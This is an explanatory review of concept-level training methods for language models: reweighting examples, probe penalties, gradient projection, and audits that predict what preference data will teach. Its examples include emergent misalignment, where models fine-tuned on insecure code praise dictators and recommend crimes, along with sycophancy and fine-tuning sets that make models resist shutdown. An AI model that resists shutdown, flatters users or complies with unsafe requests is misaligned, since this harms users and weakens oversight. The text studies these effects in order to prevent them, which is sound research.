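# Concept-level interventions in neural network training: reweighting examples, probe penalties and gradient projection

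## What it means to intervene on a concept during training

Concept-level interventions are neural network training methods that target one named concept, such as flattery, deception or heavy formatting, and aim to leave the rest of the training unchanged. Most of the research concerns large language models, particularly post-training, in which developers take a model that has already learned to predict text and train it further to follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests and write in a certain style. The methods depend on detectors from interpretability, the branch of machine learning that studies what happens inside a network.

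Developers usually adjust training with single numbers that affect everything the model learns, such as the size of each step, the length of the run, and the strength of a penalty for drifting away from the original model. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) attributes some familiar faults of chat assistants, such as over-styled answers and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), to the related habit of combining many different goals into one reward number. Developers who work this way see little of what the model learns from their data.

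### One training step

The behaviour of a neural network depends on its weights, which in a large model are billions of numbers. Training adjusts them by repeating one step many times. In the forward pass the network processes a small batch of examples and outputs, at each position in the text, a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). A loss function turns this output into a single number, which is low when the network gave high probability to the text that the trainer wanted. The backward pass computes the gradient, which records for every weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. The optimiser then moves all the weights a short way against the gradient. In the simplest version,

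$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_\theta\, \ell_i$$

where θ stands for the weights, ℓ_i for the loss on example i, N for the number of examples in the batch and η for the learning rate. Fine-tuning, the general name for further training of a finished model, uses small values of η. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the figures for the open model OLMo 2: a peak of 3 × 10⁻⁴ in the original training and 1 × 10⁻⁵ in the first round of fine-tuning. Practical optimisers such as Adam rescale the gradient weight by weight before the step, but η still multiplies the whole result.

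Changing the learning rate η does not let a trainer choose which concepts a model learns from a text. *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, gives the example of a text that does simple arithmetic in the voice of a pirate. A model that trains on many such texts gets better at arithmetic, but it also starts to talk like a pirate all the time. The same gradient teaches both, because the digits and the pirate words occur in the same sentences and count toward the same loss. Halving η halves how much the model learns of each per step, and a longer run at the lower rate brings both back. Goodfire calls this kind of learning "all-or-nothing". When its researchers split the gradient of one such text into interpretable parts, they also found a push toward sentences that open with "So" and toward an encouraging tone, neither of which has much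 to do with arithmetic.

Goodfire acknowledges in the essay that ordinary methods would fix this case. Someone who dislikes the pirate voice can generate the same solutions in plain English, or train on pairs in which the plain version is preferred. Both remedies require someone to notice the trait and produce data without it, and Goodfire argues that any corpus carries far more unintended signals than people can anticipate. That is a fair point about data curation, but it also applies in part to concept-level methods, because most of them still need a person to name the concept first.

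### Activations, directions and detectors

To act on a concept within a training step, a trainer has to find it in the numbers the network computes. A language model represents each token as a vector, and each layer in turn adds to that vector. Papers often call this running vector the residual stream. Its value at one layer for one token is an *activation*. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open-weight model of moderate size, each of the 48 layers produces an activation of 5,120 numbers per token.

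A *concept direction* is a direction in activation space along which the network represents a concept, at least approximately. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) uses the working requirement that the projection h·d should move steadily with the presence of the concept in the text, where h is the activation and d is a unit vector along the direction. The idea has a long history in work on word vectors, where the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" roughly equals the difference between those for "man" and "woman".

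The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent concepts as directions. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) separate a strong version, in which all the features a network uses are directions, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version has concrete counterexamples, such as the circle in which several language models arrange the days of the week. Much evidence supports the weak version, including studies that found directions for sycophancy, deception, refusal and truthfulness, which are the sort of concepts trainers want to control. But the weak version is hard to refute, and a direction for one concept in one model is no evidence about other concepts or other models. Lee and colleagues conclude that the claim that a concept is a direction has a definite meaning only when the model, the layer, the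 definition of the concept and the test data are specified. A trainer who plans to act on a direction therefore needs to check it for the model, layer, definition and data they are using.

The commonest detector is a *probe*, a small classifier, usually linear, that reads a concept off the activations. The trainer collects activations from texts with and without the concept, and fits a weight vector w and an offset b so that

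$$p(h) = \sigma(w^\top h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

is close to 1 on texts that show the concept and close to 0 on the others. The quantity inside the brackets, w·h + b, is the logit. It estimates the log-odds that the concept is present, and it can take any value, whereas p stays between 0 and 1. The definition of the concept matters a great deal here. Lee and colleagues recount the case of a small model that learned from records of the board game Othello. Probes that had to tell its black pieces from its white ones reached only 62–75% accuracy, which looked like a failure of linearity. Probes for "my piece" against "your piece" reached 99% in the fourth of seven layers.

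A *persona vector* is a direction for a character trait, and it needs no classifier. In the procedure that Lambert describes, a language model first receives a plain description of the trait and writes pairs of system prompts (standing instructions to the model under study), one to bring the trait out and one to suppress it. The model under study answers questions under both kinds of prompt. The researcher averages its activations over the tokens of each response at a chosen layer, and then takes the difference between the two group means:

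$$v = \frac{1}{|S^+|}\sum_{i \in S^+} a_i \;-\; \frac{1}{|S^-|}\sum_{j \in S^-} a_j$$

Here S⁺ is the set of responses that show the trait, S⁻ is the set that do not, and a_i is the mean activation of response i. The mean difference v can point in a different direction from a probe's w, even when both come from the same data, because v includes every average difference between the two groups, while a fitted probe gives less weight to directions in which activations vary widely within each group.

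A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) finds directions without labels. It is a second, much smaller network whose task is to rebuild each activation from a few active parts:

$$h \approx b + \sum_k f_k(h)\, d_k$$

where only a handful of the strengths f_k(h) differ from zero for any one token. Each direction d_k, with its strength, is an SAE feature. People or language models name the features afterwards by looking at the texts on which they are active. The best-known example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in the model Claude 3 Sonnet: when researchers at Anthropic turned it up, the model's answers drifted toward the bridge. Features often come out narrower than the behaviour of interest. Bhalla and colleagues found it necessary to group features into clusters before they could speak of something as broad as a habit of refusing.

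All of these detectors can pick up more than the intended concept from the data used to build them. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) points out that networks store many concepts in overlapping parts of the same space, and that a direction computed from a limited set of contrasting texts can also capture factors that happen to accompany the concept. If all the flattering responses in S⁺ are also long, the vector for flattery is partly a vector for length. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) adds that directions can change between layers and languages, and are rarely at right angles to one another. An intervention on one concept will therefore usually have a small effect on neighbouring concepts.

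### Three ways of training a language model

In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) the model imitates example responses. For a prompt x and a response y with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss is

$$\ell_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where π_θ is the probability that the model assigns. Trainers normally leave the tokens of the prompt out of the sum, so that the model learns to answer and does not learn to predict what users ask. Every token of the response counts equally. In the pirate text, a "7" and an "arr" each contribute one term.

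*Preference optimisation* works from comparisons. Each example holds a prompt, a chosen response y_c and a rejected one y_r. The most widely used algorithm, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), compares the model with a frozen copy of its starting point, π_ref, and has the loss

$$\ell_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_c) - \rho(y_r)]\big), \qquad \rho(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

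Here ρ(y) measures how much more probable the response y has become since training began, and β is a constant that the trainer chooses. A step on this loss raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. As Lambert explains, the gradient includes a factor between 0 and 1 that is large when the model still ranks the pair wrongly. At the start, when the model and its copy agree, the factor is one half for every pair. The factor depends on the pair as a whole, so when the chosen response is both more accurate and full of bold headings, the step favours both.

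*Reinforcement learning* lets the model write its own responses. A reward function r, often a second network that imitates human judgements, gives each response a number, and training raises the probability of responses with high reward. Without a brake the model tends to exploit errors in the reward, so trainers subtract a penalty for distance from the starting model and maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

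The Kullback–Leibler divergence D_KL measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the reference model, and β sets the price of moving. Bhalla and colleagues use a known solution of this problem to show what β can and cannot do. If the reward is really a bundle of judgements on separate concepts, each with a classifier score c_i(x, y), and if those concepts are statistically independent, then the best possible model satisfies

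$$\log \pi^*(y|x) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x) + \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i \log c_i(x,y) + K(x)$$

with K(x) a term that does not depend on the response. The factor 1/β stands in front of the whole sum. A higher β weakens the pull toward helpfulness and the pull toward flattery by the same proportion, much as a lower learning rate slows arithmetic and pirate speech together. Real concepts are rarely independent, so the equation is an idealisation, but dependence between concepts would hardly make a single β more selective.

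### Two usual test problems

Researchers mostly test concept-level methods on one of two problems. The better known is *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) lists insecure code, bad medical advice and risky financial advice among the narrow domains that produce it. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 when they fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws, and it then praised dictators and recommended crimes. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course, which suggests that the implied intent behind the code caused the misalignment.

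Reported rates of emergent misalignment require careful interpretation. In the usual protocol, a judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 on alignment and at least 50 on coherence. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that Betley and colleagues found 20% of answers misaligned on eight selected questions but only 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. The original result for the control, an educational version of the insecure code data, also does not always replicate. In Nadaf's own runs on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time, and models trained on the educational version did so 4.5 to 8.0% of the time.

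A more sensitive measurement did find the contrast. Nadaf computed how the first optimiser step would change the model's preference between a misaligned and an aligned answer to the same unrelated question. The step on insecure code favoured the misaligned answer more than the step on the educational version did in 69% of 75 groups of prompts. The difference was small, about 7% of what the two datasets had in common, and the gradient of harmless chat pointed toward misaligned answers more closely than the gradient of insecure code did. So the first step on insecure code already teaches some general misalignment along with the narrow task, but anyone who inspected only the raw gradient would have identified harmless chat as the dangerous dataset.

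One explanation of emergent misalignment is that the network already has directions for villainous or deceptive characters from its original training, and that fine-tuning amplifies them. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) supports this with SAE features from four models. If the explanation is right, emergent misalignment is a natural target for concept-level methods. However, the concept may not be uniform. Weckauff and colleagues found that some models that produce harmful answers describe themselves as misaligned, while others describe themselves as aligned.

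The other test problem is *spurious correlation*, a link between two properties that holds in the training data only because of how the data was collected. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) gives a simple example. The experimenters selected positive restaurant reviews that mention ambiance and negative ones that do not, and a model trained on this selection learned to predict a positive review whenever ambiance came up. Changing the training algorithm does not reliably fix the problem. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) planted such links in 10% or 90% of the data for mathematics, instruction-following and document questions, and compared SFT, DPO and another preference method. Performance was often worse at 90%, and none of the three methods was consistently best.

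*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) treats emergent misalignment as a case of spurious correlation. The people who produced the insecure code asked for concealed flaws, so every example carries both the task of writing such code and the traits of a malicious author. The paper writes each example's gradient as the sum of a task part and a spurious part. It presents this split as a modelling assumption, which may fail where the task and the traits rely on the same mechanisms in the network, but most methods in this field assume something like it.

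### Where a concept can enter the step

A schematic version of the training step has four places in which a trainer can insert information about a concept:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, P\!\left(\sum_i w_i\, \nabla_\theta\!\left[\ell(\tilde h_i, y_i) + \lambda s_i\right]\right)$$

Ordinary training sets every weight w_i to 1/N, sets λ to zero, lets P pass the gradient through unchanged, and uses the activations h_i exactly as the network computes them.

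The weight w_i determines how much an example counts during training. Reweighting lowers it for examples in which a detector finds the concept, and filtering sets it to zero. Both methods can also work on individual tokens, which would suit a text with a few pirate words in an otherwise plain solution.

The term λs_i adds a concept score to the loss. With a probe penalty, the gradient flows back through the probe into the network, so each update acts directly on the activations the probe reads. In reinforcement learning, the score can instead enter the reward as a plain number, with no gradient through the probe. Training then changes the model only by making responses with poor scores less likely.

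The function P represents a change to the backward pass. Gradient projection subtracts the part of the gradient that lies along a chosen direction. It doesn't change the loss, so weights that produce the trait still lower the loss on examples that have it, and the projection blocks only one way for training to reach those weights.

The tilde on h̃_i marks a change to the forward pass. The trainer removes the concept's direction from the activations, or adds it, during training and stops when training ends. Adding an instruction to the prompt that asks for the unwanted trait is also a change of this kind, because it changes what the network computes but not the data or the loss formula.

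Bhalla and colleagues argue that changes to the data, the prompt, the activations and the reward share a principle they call explaining away, in which something other than the weights accounts for the concept, so the model does not need to learn it. This is a persuasive description of what the methods aim at, but where one intervenes still matters in practice. Nadaf removed the same set of directions once from the activations and once from the weight gradient, and only the removal from the activations prevented emergent misalignment. This result comes from a single 14-billion-parameter model, but it is reason enough to consider each point of intervention separately.

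### A toy batch

A small invented batch makes the differences between the interventions easy to calculate. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, one for the task and one for an unwanted trait. Each example pushes the activation in the direction that lowers its own loss fastest, and a detector gives each example a concept score between 0 and 1.

| Example | Push along the task | Push along the trait | Concept score |
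|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| C | 1 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| D | 1 | 2.3 | 1.0 |

All four examples teach the task equally well, but C and D supply half of the push along the task and 95% of the push along the trait. The mean push is (1, 1), so ordinary training moves the activation as far toward the trait as toward the task. The trainer wants a move along (1, 0). A learning rate η of 0.1 gives a move of (0.1, 0.1) and a rate of 0.05 gives (0.05, 0.05), so changing η doesn't change the ratio. The scores only roughly follow the pushes, as one would expect of a real detector. D pushes about 50% harder than C along the trait, but its score is only a quarter higher.

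In one respect the toy is much too kind. It moves the activation directly, whereas real training moves activations only through the weights. Let J_i be the matrix that records how the activation on example i responds to small changes in the weights below that layer. A plain gradient step on example i then moves the activation on another example j by approximately

$$\Delta h_j \approx -\eta\, J_j J_i^\top\, \nabla_{h_i} \ell_i$$

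The product of the two matrices mixes the coordinates, so even example A, which has no push along the trait, can shift the trait coordinate on other texts if the weights it changes also affect that coordinate. For the same reason, deleting the trait part of the push at the activation does not guarantee that the activation will stay fixed along the trait after the weights change. The toy batch in effect replaces this product with the identity matrix.

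## Finding out which concepts a dataset would teach

The toy batch came with its trait axis marked, but a real training set does not, so developers have to find out which concepts the examples carry before they can block or strengthen one. Reading the data, the obvious method, can fail badly. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used automated search to build 6,575 small fine-tuning datasets that change a model's behaviour on subjects the data never mentions. One consists of everyday questions and answers, yet a model fine-tuned on it apologises repeatedly when criticised by a user.

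Ye and colleagues showed 64 of these datasets to machine learning researchers and asked which of eight behaviours each would produce. In 63% of trials, the 21 researchers who passed an attention check named a behaviour that the dataset did produce, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model from OpenAI, did so in 86% of trials, but much of that score came from answering "resisting shutdown", which two thirds of the datasets cause. The model named the one behaviour the dataset was built to produce in 57% of trials and the researchers did in 21%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Part of the search for these datasets favoured ones that language models misjudged, so the effects of ordinary data are probably easier to predict.

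Researchers can also use interpretability to look for concepts in the learning signal itself. They have split both the gradient of a single text and the reward behind a whole preference dataset into concepts.

### Splitting a gradient

Goodfire found the unwanted pushes in its pirate text with a short calculation. At a layer for which an SAE exists, the backward pass gives a gradient g_t for each token t, which records how fast the loss would rise if the activation h_t moved in any given direction. The calculation takes the inner product of g_t with each feature's direction d_k, multiplies it by the feature's strength f_k on that token, and averages over the T tokens of the text:

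$$A_k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_k(h_t)\; d_k^\top g_t$$

Multiplying by f_k makes A_k measure how sensitive the loss is to a proportional strengthening of feature k. In the SAE's decomposition, f_k(h_t)·d_k is the part of the activation that belongs to feature k, and if that part grew by 1%, the loss would change by about 1% of f_k(h_t)·d_k·g_t. A negative score means that a stronger feature would lower the loss, so training pushes toward it. Suppose that in a text of ten tokens a pirate feature has strength 2 on three tokens, with d_k·g_t = −0.4 on each. Its score is 3 × 2 × (−0.4) / 10 = −0.24. An arithmetic feature with strength 1 on five tokens and d_k·g_t = −0.5 on each scores −0.25, so training on the text would push toward both features about equally.

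Because of the same multiplication, a feature that is inactive throughout the text scores zero, however steeply the loss falls along its direction. The method therefore ranks concepts that the text already evokes in the model and misses any that training would activate for the first time. It also measures a change to the activations on one text, whereas the training step changes weights, and the effect of that change on other texts depends on the matrix product described above. Goodfire calls the calculation "somewhat hacky" and demonstrates it on a single example. The misleading raw gradients in Nadaf's experiment are a good reason not to treat a large score as a prediction of what the model will learn.

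### Splitting a reward

A reward can be split without looking at any single step, because the best possible outcome of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has an exact formula. Written out for one prompt x, the objective given earlier is to maximise

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y|x)\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y|x) \log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

Now define a candidate solution by multiplying the reference probabilities by exp(r/β) and rescaling them to sum to one:

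$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

This definition gives log π_ref = log π* − r/β + log Z. Putting that into J makes the reward terms cancel, which leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on π. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the only optimal policy. Researchers call π* an exponential tilt of the reference model.

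Bhalla and colleagues then write the reward as a sum of log concept scores, r = Σ log c_i. The exponential turns the sum into a product, so π* is proportional to π_ref multiplied by each c_i raised to the power 1/β. Taking logarithms gives the additive equation quoted earlier, with K(x) = −log Z(x). Suppose the reference model gives two answers equal probability. Both score 0.9 for accuracy, but one scores 0.8 for flattery and the other 0.4. At β = 1, π* is twice as likely to produce the more flattering answer, and at β = 0.5 it is four times as likely. Accuracy cancels from the ratio, so the difference comes entirely from flattery. Subtracting log c_flattery from the reward would make the two answers equally likely again.

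This clean separation requires the concepts to be statistically independent. If each c_i is the probability that a response passes the test for concept i, their product is the probability of passing all the tests only if passing some doesn't change the probability of passing the others. Bold text and headings are clearly not independent. Their classifiers partly measure the same habit, so the product counts that habit twice, and removing the term for bold text also removes some of the reward for headings. Bhalla and colleagues state the independence assumption openly and attribute their main failures to cases where it doesn't hold.

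The formula also doesn't determine which concepts to use, since one can write the same reward as a sum of log scores in infinitely many ways. And it describes the result of perfect optimisation, whereas the standard DPO run in the Llama-3.1-8B experiments makes a single pass through the data. The derivation supports a strategy of searching for concepts that separate well-rewarded responses from badly rewarded ones, then testing by experiment whether the model learns them.

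In preference data, the chosen response stands in for the well-rewarded one. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, applied SAEs to seven such datasets and found that a small number of human-readable features account for most of the predictable preference signal. An earlier workshop paper, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, reached a similar result on six datasets with 5 to 10 plain-language concepts, such as "provides a multi-paragraph response using headers". The workshop paper decomposes text embeddings, so its concepts describe what raters favoured but don't directly show how a particular model represents it.

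### The Dolci audit

Bhalla and colleagues use the activations of the model they are about to train, and afterwards compare their predictions with the result. The dataset is Dolci, from the open Olmo 3 project of the Allen Institute for AI, which includes about 260,000 preference pairs. The model is Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, which they had already fine-tuned on Dolci's example responses. On this model they trained an SAE with about 65,000 features. (Their main text places it at layer 24 and their appendix at layer 20, with partly different training texts, which anyone who wants to reproduce the audit would need to resolve.)

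The audit has two versions. The feature-first version starts from concepts in the responses and finds where in the dataset the labels favour or penalise them. It first profiles each response by measuring the share of tokens on which each feature is active. For feature g in pair i, this share is q⁺ for the chosen response and q⁻ for the rejected one.

Bhalla and colleagues then group features that fire together. They measure how strongly each pair of features tends to fire on the same texts, keep the strongest 1% of these links, and run an algorithm that finds densely connected communities. This yields 814 feature clusters, R₁ to R₈₁₄.

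They then sort the preference pairs by subject into 512 data clusters, using the summed activity of both responses, q⁺ + q⁻, so that the sorting ignores which response was chosen. Two pairs about graphic violence end up together even if the chosen response is a refusal in one and a graphic description in the other. If they had sorted by the difference between chosen and rejected responses, they would later have found differences simply because they had used those differences to build the clusters. They exclude the 5% of pairs with the least activity from the analysis.

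Only now do the labels come in. For each pair and each feature cluster, the audit computes a signed score

$$u_{i,m} = \frac{1}{|R_m|}\sum_{g \in R_m}\Big(\mathbf{1}[q^+_{i,g} > 0.01] - \mathbf{1}[q^-_{i,g} > 0.01]\Big)$$

A feature contributes +1 if it is active on more than 1% of the tokens of the chosen response but not of the rejected one, −1 in the opposite case, and 0 if both or neither pass the threshold. The difference score for data cluster B_k and feature cluster R_m is then

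$$\Delta_{k,m} = \text{mean of } u_{i,m} \text{ inside } B_k \;-\; \text{mean of } u_{i,m} \text{ outside } B_k$$

If six features in a cluster of ten refusal features pass the threshold only in the rejected response, the pair scores −0.6. If pairs about weapons average −0.30 and all other pairs average +0.05, Δ is −0.35, which suggests that the labels penalise refusal when the subject is weapons. Subtracting the outside mean removes general effects, such as a tendency for chosen responses to be longer and so activate more features. But a habit that the labels reward equally everywhere, as they might reward bold text, gets a Δ near zero in every data cluster, so an auditor also has to look at the plain averages.

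The last step is a split-half check, in which the audit recomputes Δ separately on the even-numbered and odd-numbered rows and keeps a result only if Δ has the same sign in both halves. This is a weak filter by itself, because a combination with no real effect still passes about half the time, and there are more than 400,000 combinations of the 512 data clusters and 814 feature clusters. The ranking helps more, because it orders the remaining results by the smaller of the two halves' effects, so a result that is large in only one half drops down the list. By default, the viewer also hides feature clusters with fewer than ten features and data clusters with fewer than 25 pairs. A language model labels the clusters, and a person reads the examples behind the top results.

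The prompt-first version finds what the labels favour when a prompt contains a given concept. It clusters features that occur in the same prompts, and separately clusters features whose activity shifts together between rejected and chosen responses. It then takes the pairs whose prompts most strongly express one prompt cluster and compares their response shifts with those of all other pairs. This can distinguish a dataset that favours refusing dangerous requests from one that also favours refusing harmless requests for advice, which an overall count of refusals cannot do.

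### How well the audit predicted training

Bhalla and colleagues generated answers to Dolci prompts with the models from before and after DPO, ran the SAE over the answers, and compared the observed changes with the predicted ones. In the feature-first version, the chosen-minus-rejected signal in the data accounted for 90% of the variation in how much the feature clusters changed (R² = 0.9). In the prompt-first version, R² was 0.58. They had expected this figure to be lower because a prompt cluster often covers only about 0.1% of the data, or some 260 pairs, which may be too few to change the model much.

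An R² of 0.9 is impressive for a forecast made before training, but the test was lenient. The prompts came from the dataset the model had trained on, and the same SAE measured both the prediction and the outcome. Any quirk of the SAE that affects both measurements, such as features that respond to length, raises the correlation without showing that the model learned the labelled concept. The figure also comes from one model and one dataset.

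The behavioural checks are more independent. The feature-first audit flagged clusters in which the preferred response complies with an unsafe request. On HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, the model refused less often after DPO, and Bhalla and colleagues saw the same drop in larger models. Refusals of harmless requests also fell, including on XSTest, whose requests sound dangerous but are not. The benchmark results therefore confirm the predicted direction, but they are consistent with either a general shift toward compliance or a specific lesson from the flagged pairs. Distinguishing between these explanations requires retraining with the signal changed, which Bhalla and colleagues also did.

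The prompt-first audit found stranger preferences. Some pairs favour agreement with users who propose speculative physics, some favour fan fiction on questionable themes, and some contain knowledge of well-known benchmarks, which would spoil later evaluation on them. Others favour answering sensitive questions with many links, and almost all the links in the model's own answers were invented. All four behaviours became more common after DPO. When the researchers adapted the audit to data without rejected responses, they found a much larger cluster of the fan fiction in the data for the earlier fine-tuning stage, so an audit of the preference pairs alone would have attributed too much of that behaviour to DPO.

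Another kind of forecast takes less compute and doesn't use concepts. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) average the activation at the last token of each training example. Before training the model on these examples, they add a multiple of this mean to its activations while it answers test questions. If the answers shift, they predict that training would shift the answers too. They tested this on data that instils a preference for something without naming it, with the following results for Qwen3-14B.

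| Preferred object | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two forecasts are good. The third has the right direction but misses most of the change, and the fourth has the wrong direction. Wang and colleagues also tried multiples from 0 to 8 and reported the best result as the prediction. A team that hasn't yet trained the model would find it hard to choose that multiple. The method needs about a fifth of the computing time of fine-tuning, so it could serve as an early warning. But it can only detect what someone thought to test for, and the datasets it was tested on contained only biased examples.

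None of these results shows that an audit would catch side effects as obscure as the ones Ye and colleagues created. They offer their collection of datasets as a test for such methods and mention the Dolci audit as one that could be tested. That test would have to use the version of the audit that works without rejected responses, because the datasets contain only prompts and answers.

### When the target is not quite the concept

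When an audit flags a cluster or feature, the label is a short phrase. A trainer who intervenes on it acts on a direction or a classifier score, which may not match what the label describes.

A large SAE often divides one concept among many narrow features, a problem called *feature splitting*. Bhalla and colleagues give the example of bold text, which might have one feature for Markdown and another for LaTeX, a typesetting language. A trainer who acts only on the Markdown feature leaves the LaTeX feature unchanged. But a feature for bold text alone is also less likely to affect tables or emoji. In a related problem, *feature absorption*, a feature that seems to detect a concept cleanly consistently fails to activate on some kinds of cases because a narrower feature activates instead.

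Clustering only partly fixes feature splitting. The feature-first audit groups features that fire on the same texts, which works well for the various phrases of a refusal. But Markdown and LaTeX rarely occur in the same answer, so the features for Markdown bold and LaTeX bold may land in different clusters. Bold text and headings often occur together, so their features may land in the same cluster. Co-occurrence is a reasonable proxy for shared meaning, but relying on it groups correlated concepts that the trainer hoped to separate.

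Probes tend to detect a broader concept than intended. Bhalla and colleagues trained linear probes to detect one formatting attribute, but the probes behaved like detectors of style in general. Ordinary test data won't reveal this problem if the attribute and the style also occur together there. Testing the probe on texts that have one without the other, such as plain prose with a single bold word, can reveal it.

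A direction that detects a concept accurately may still be poor at changing the model's behaviour. Drechsel and Herbold (2026), in *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, built directions for the same concepts from activations, from gradients with respect to activations, and from gradients with respect to weights, and compared them on 15 tasks and ten language models. Directions from activations, built much like persona vectors, were best at recognising a concept, while directions from gradients were best at changing the model's output. Features from existing SAEs were far worse than gradient directions at changing output. The tasks concern properties that show at a single word, such as gender, language or grammatical number, so the result may not carry over to flattery or deception, which spread over a whole response. It suggests that a trainer should test a direction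 for its intended use, and might use one direction to find a concept and another to act on it.

Other concepts lie along curved surfaces, which Goodfire acknowledges current tools describe poorly. The days of the week, for example, lie on a circle, so the step from Monday to Tuesday points in a different direction from the step from Thursday to Friday. An SAE can cover the circle with several features, each active on one part of it, but then a single change in the model appears as many small changes along different features, and blocking one of them leaves the others.

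The target can also move, because training changes the network in which the auditor found it. SAEs trained separately at different points are hard to compare, since each numbers its features arbitrarily. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training one SAE per layer on activations pooled from the original model and all its later checkpoints. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics with reinforcement learning and found that only about ten features changed substantially at layer 27. The largest change in mean activation was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27. The features that grew stronger mostly marked arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks and the edges of formulas, and about 86% of that growth occurred in the first 50 steps.

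This is encouraging for reusing an old SAE during a short run, though it comes from a small model with a narrow task. A shared SAE also measures only how active each direction is at each checkpoint, not whether the direction still means the same thing. But when Bhalla and colleagues steered along a refusal direction during DPO, that direction had less influence on the model's refusals afterwards. A direction recomputed from the trained model was also weaker than the original had been before training, though by a smaller margin. Drift may therefore be worst for the concept the trainer is acting on, so a detector that was accurate at the start of a run needs to be retested on later checkpoints.

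## Reweighting and filtering examples by concept

The least invasive concept-level intervention is to change how much each training example counts. The network, the loss on each example and the optimiser stay the same. A trainer can score each example for the concept in advance, using the starting model, so changes to the model during training don't make the detector less accurate. The trainer can also read the flagged examples before deciding what to do with them.

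### The weighted loss

Methods of this kind minimise some version of

$$L(\theta) = \frac{\sum_i w(s_i)\,\ell_i(\theta)}{\sum_i w(s_i)}$$

where s_i is the concept score of example i and w is a function that the trainer chooses. Hard filtering sets w to 1 below a threshold and to 0 above it. Soft weighting lowers w gradually, for instance with w = 1 − s.

In the toy batch, w = 1 − s gives examples A to D the weights 1, 0.9, 0.2 and 0, which sum to 2.1. The weighted push along the task is also 2.1, and the weighted push along the trait is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.48. Dividing both by 2.1 gives (1, 0.23), compared with (1, 1) in ordinary training. The trait still grows at about a quarter of the ordinary rate, so a run 4.4 times as long would produce as much of it as ordinary training. A hard filter at 0.5 keeps only A and B and gives (1, 0.1), but discards half of the examples that teach the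 task. Both methods depend heavily on the detector. If it wrongly gave D a score of 0, the soft weights would produce (1, 0.90), which is hardly better than ordinary training.

With weights on single tokens, the supervised loss becomes

$$\ell_i = -\sum_t m_{i,t}\,\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

with m_{i,t} = 0 for tokens that carry the concept and 1 for the rest.

With preference data, the trainer can also swap the chosen and rejected responses. The DPO loss of a pair is −log σ(z), where z = β[ρ(y_c) − ρ(y_r)], and the swap turns it into −log σ(−z). At the start of training z is zero and the two gradients are exactly opposite, so a swap acts like a weight of −1. Later the two methods differ. With a weight of −1, the loss would keep falling without limit as z decreases, whereas the gradient of the swapped loss shrinks toward zero once the model prefers the newly chosen response. In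 the toy batch, giving C and D a weight of −1 and dividing by four produces a push of (0, −0.9). This reverses the push toward the trait, but it also cancels the batch's training signal for the task. Swapping is therefore safest when the flagged pairs carry little training signal apart from the trait.

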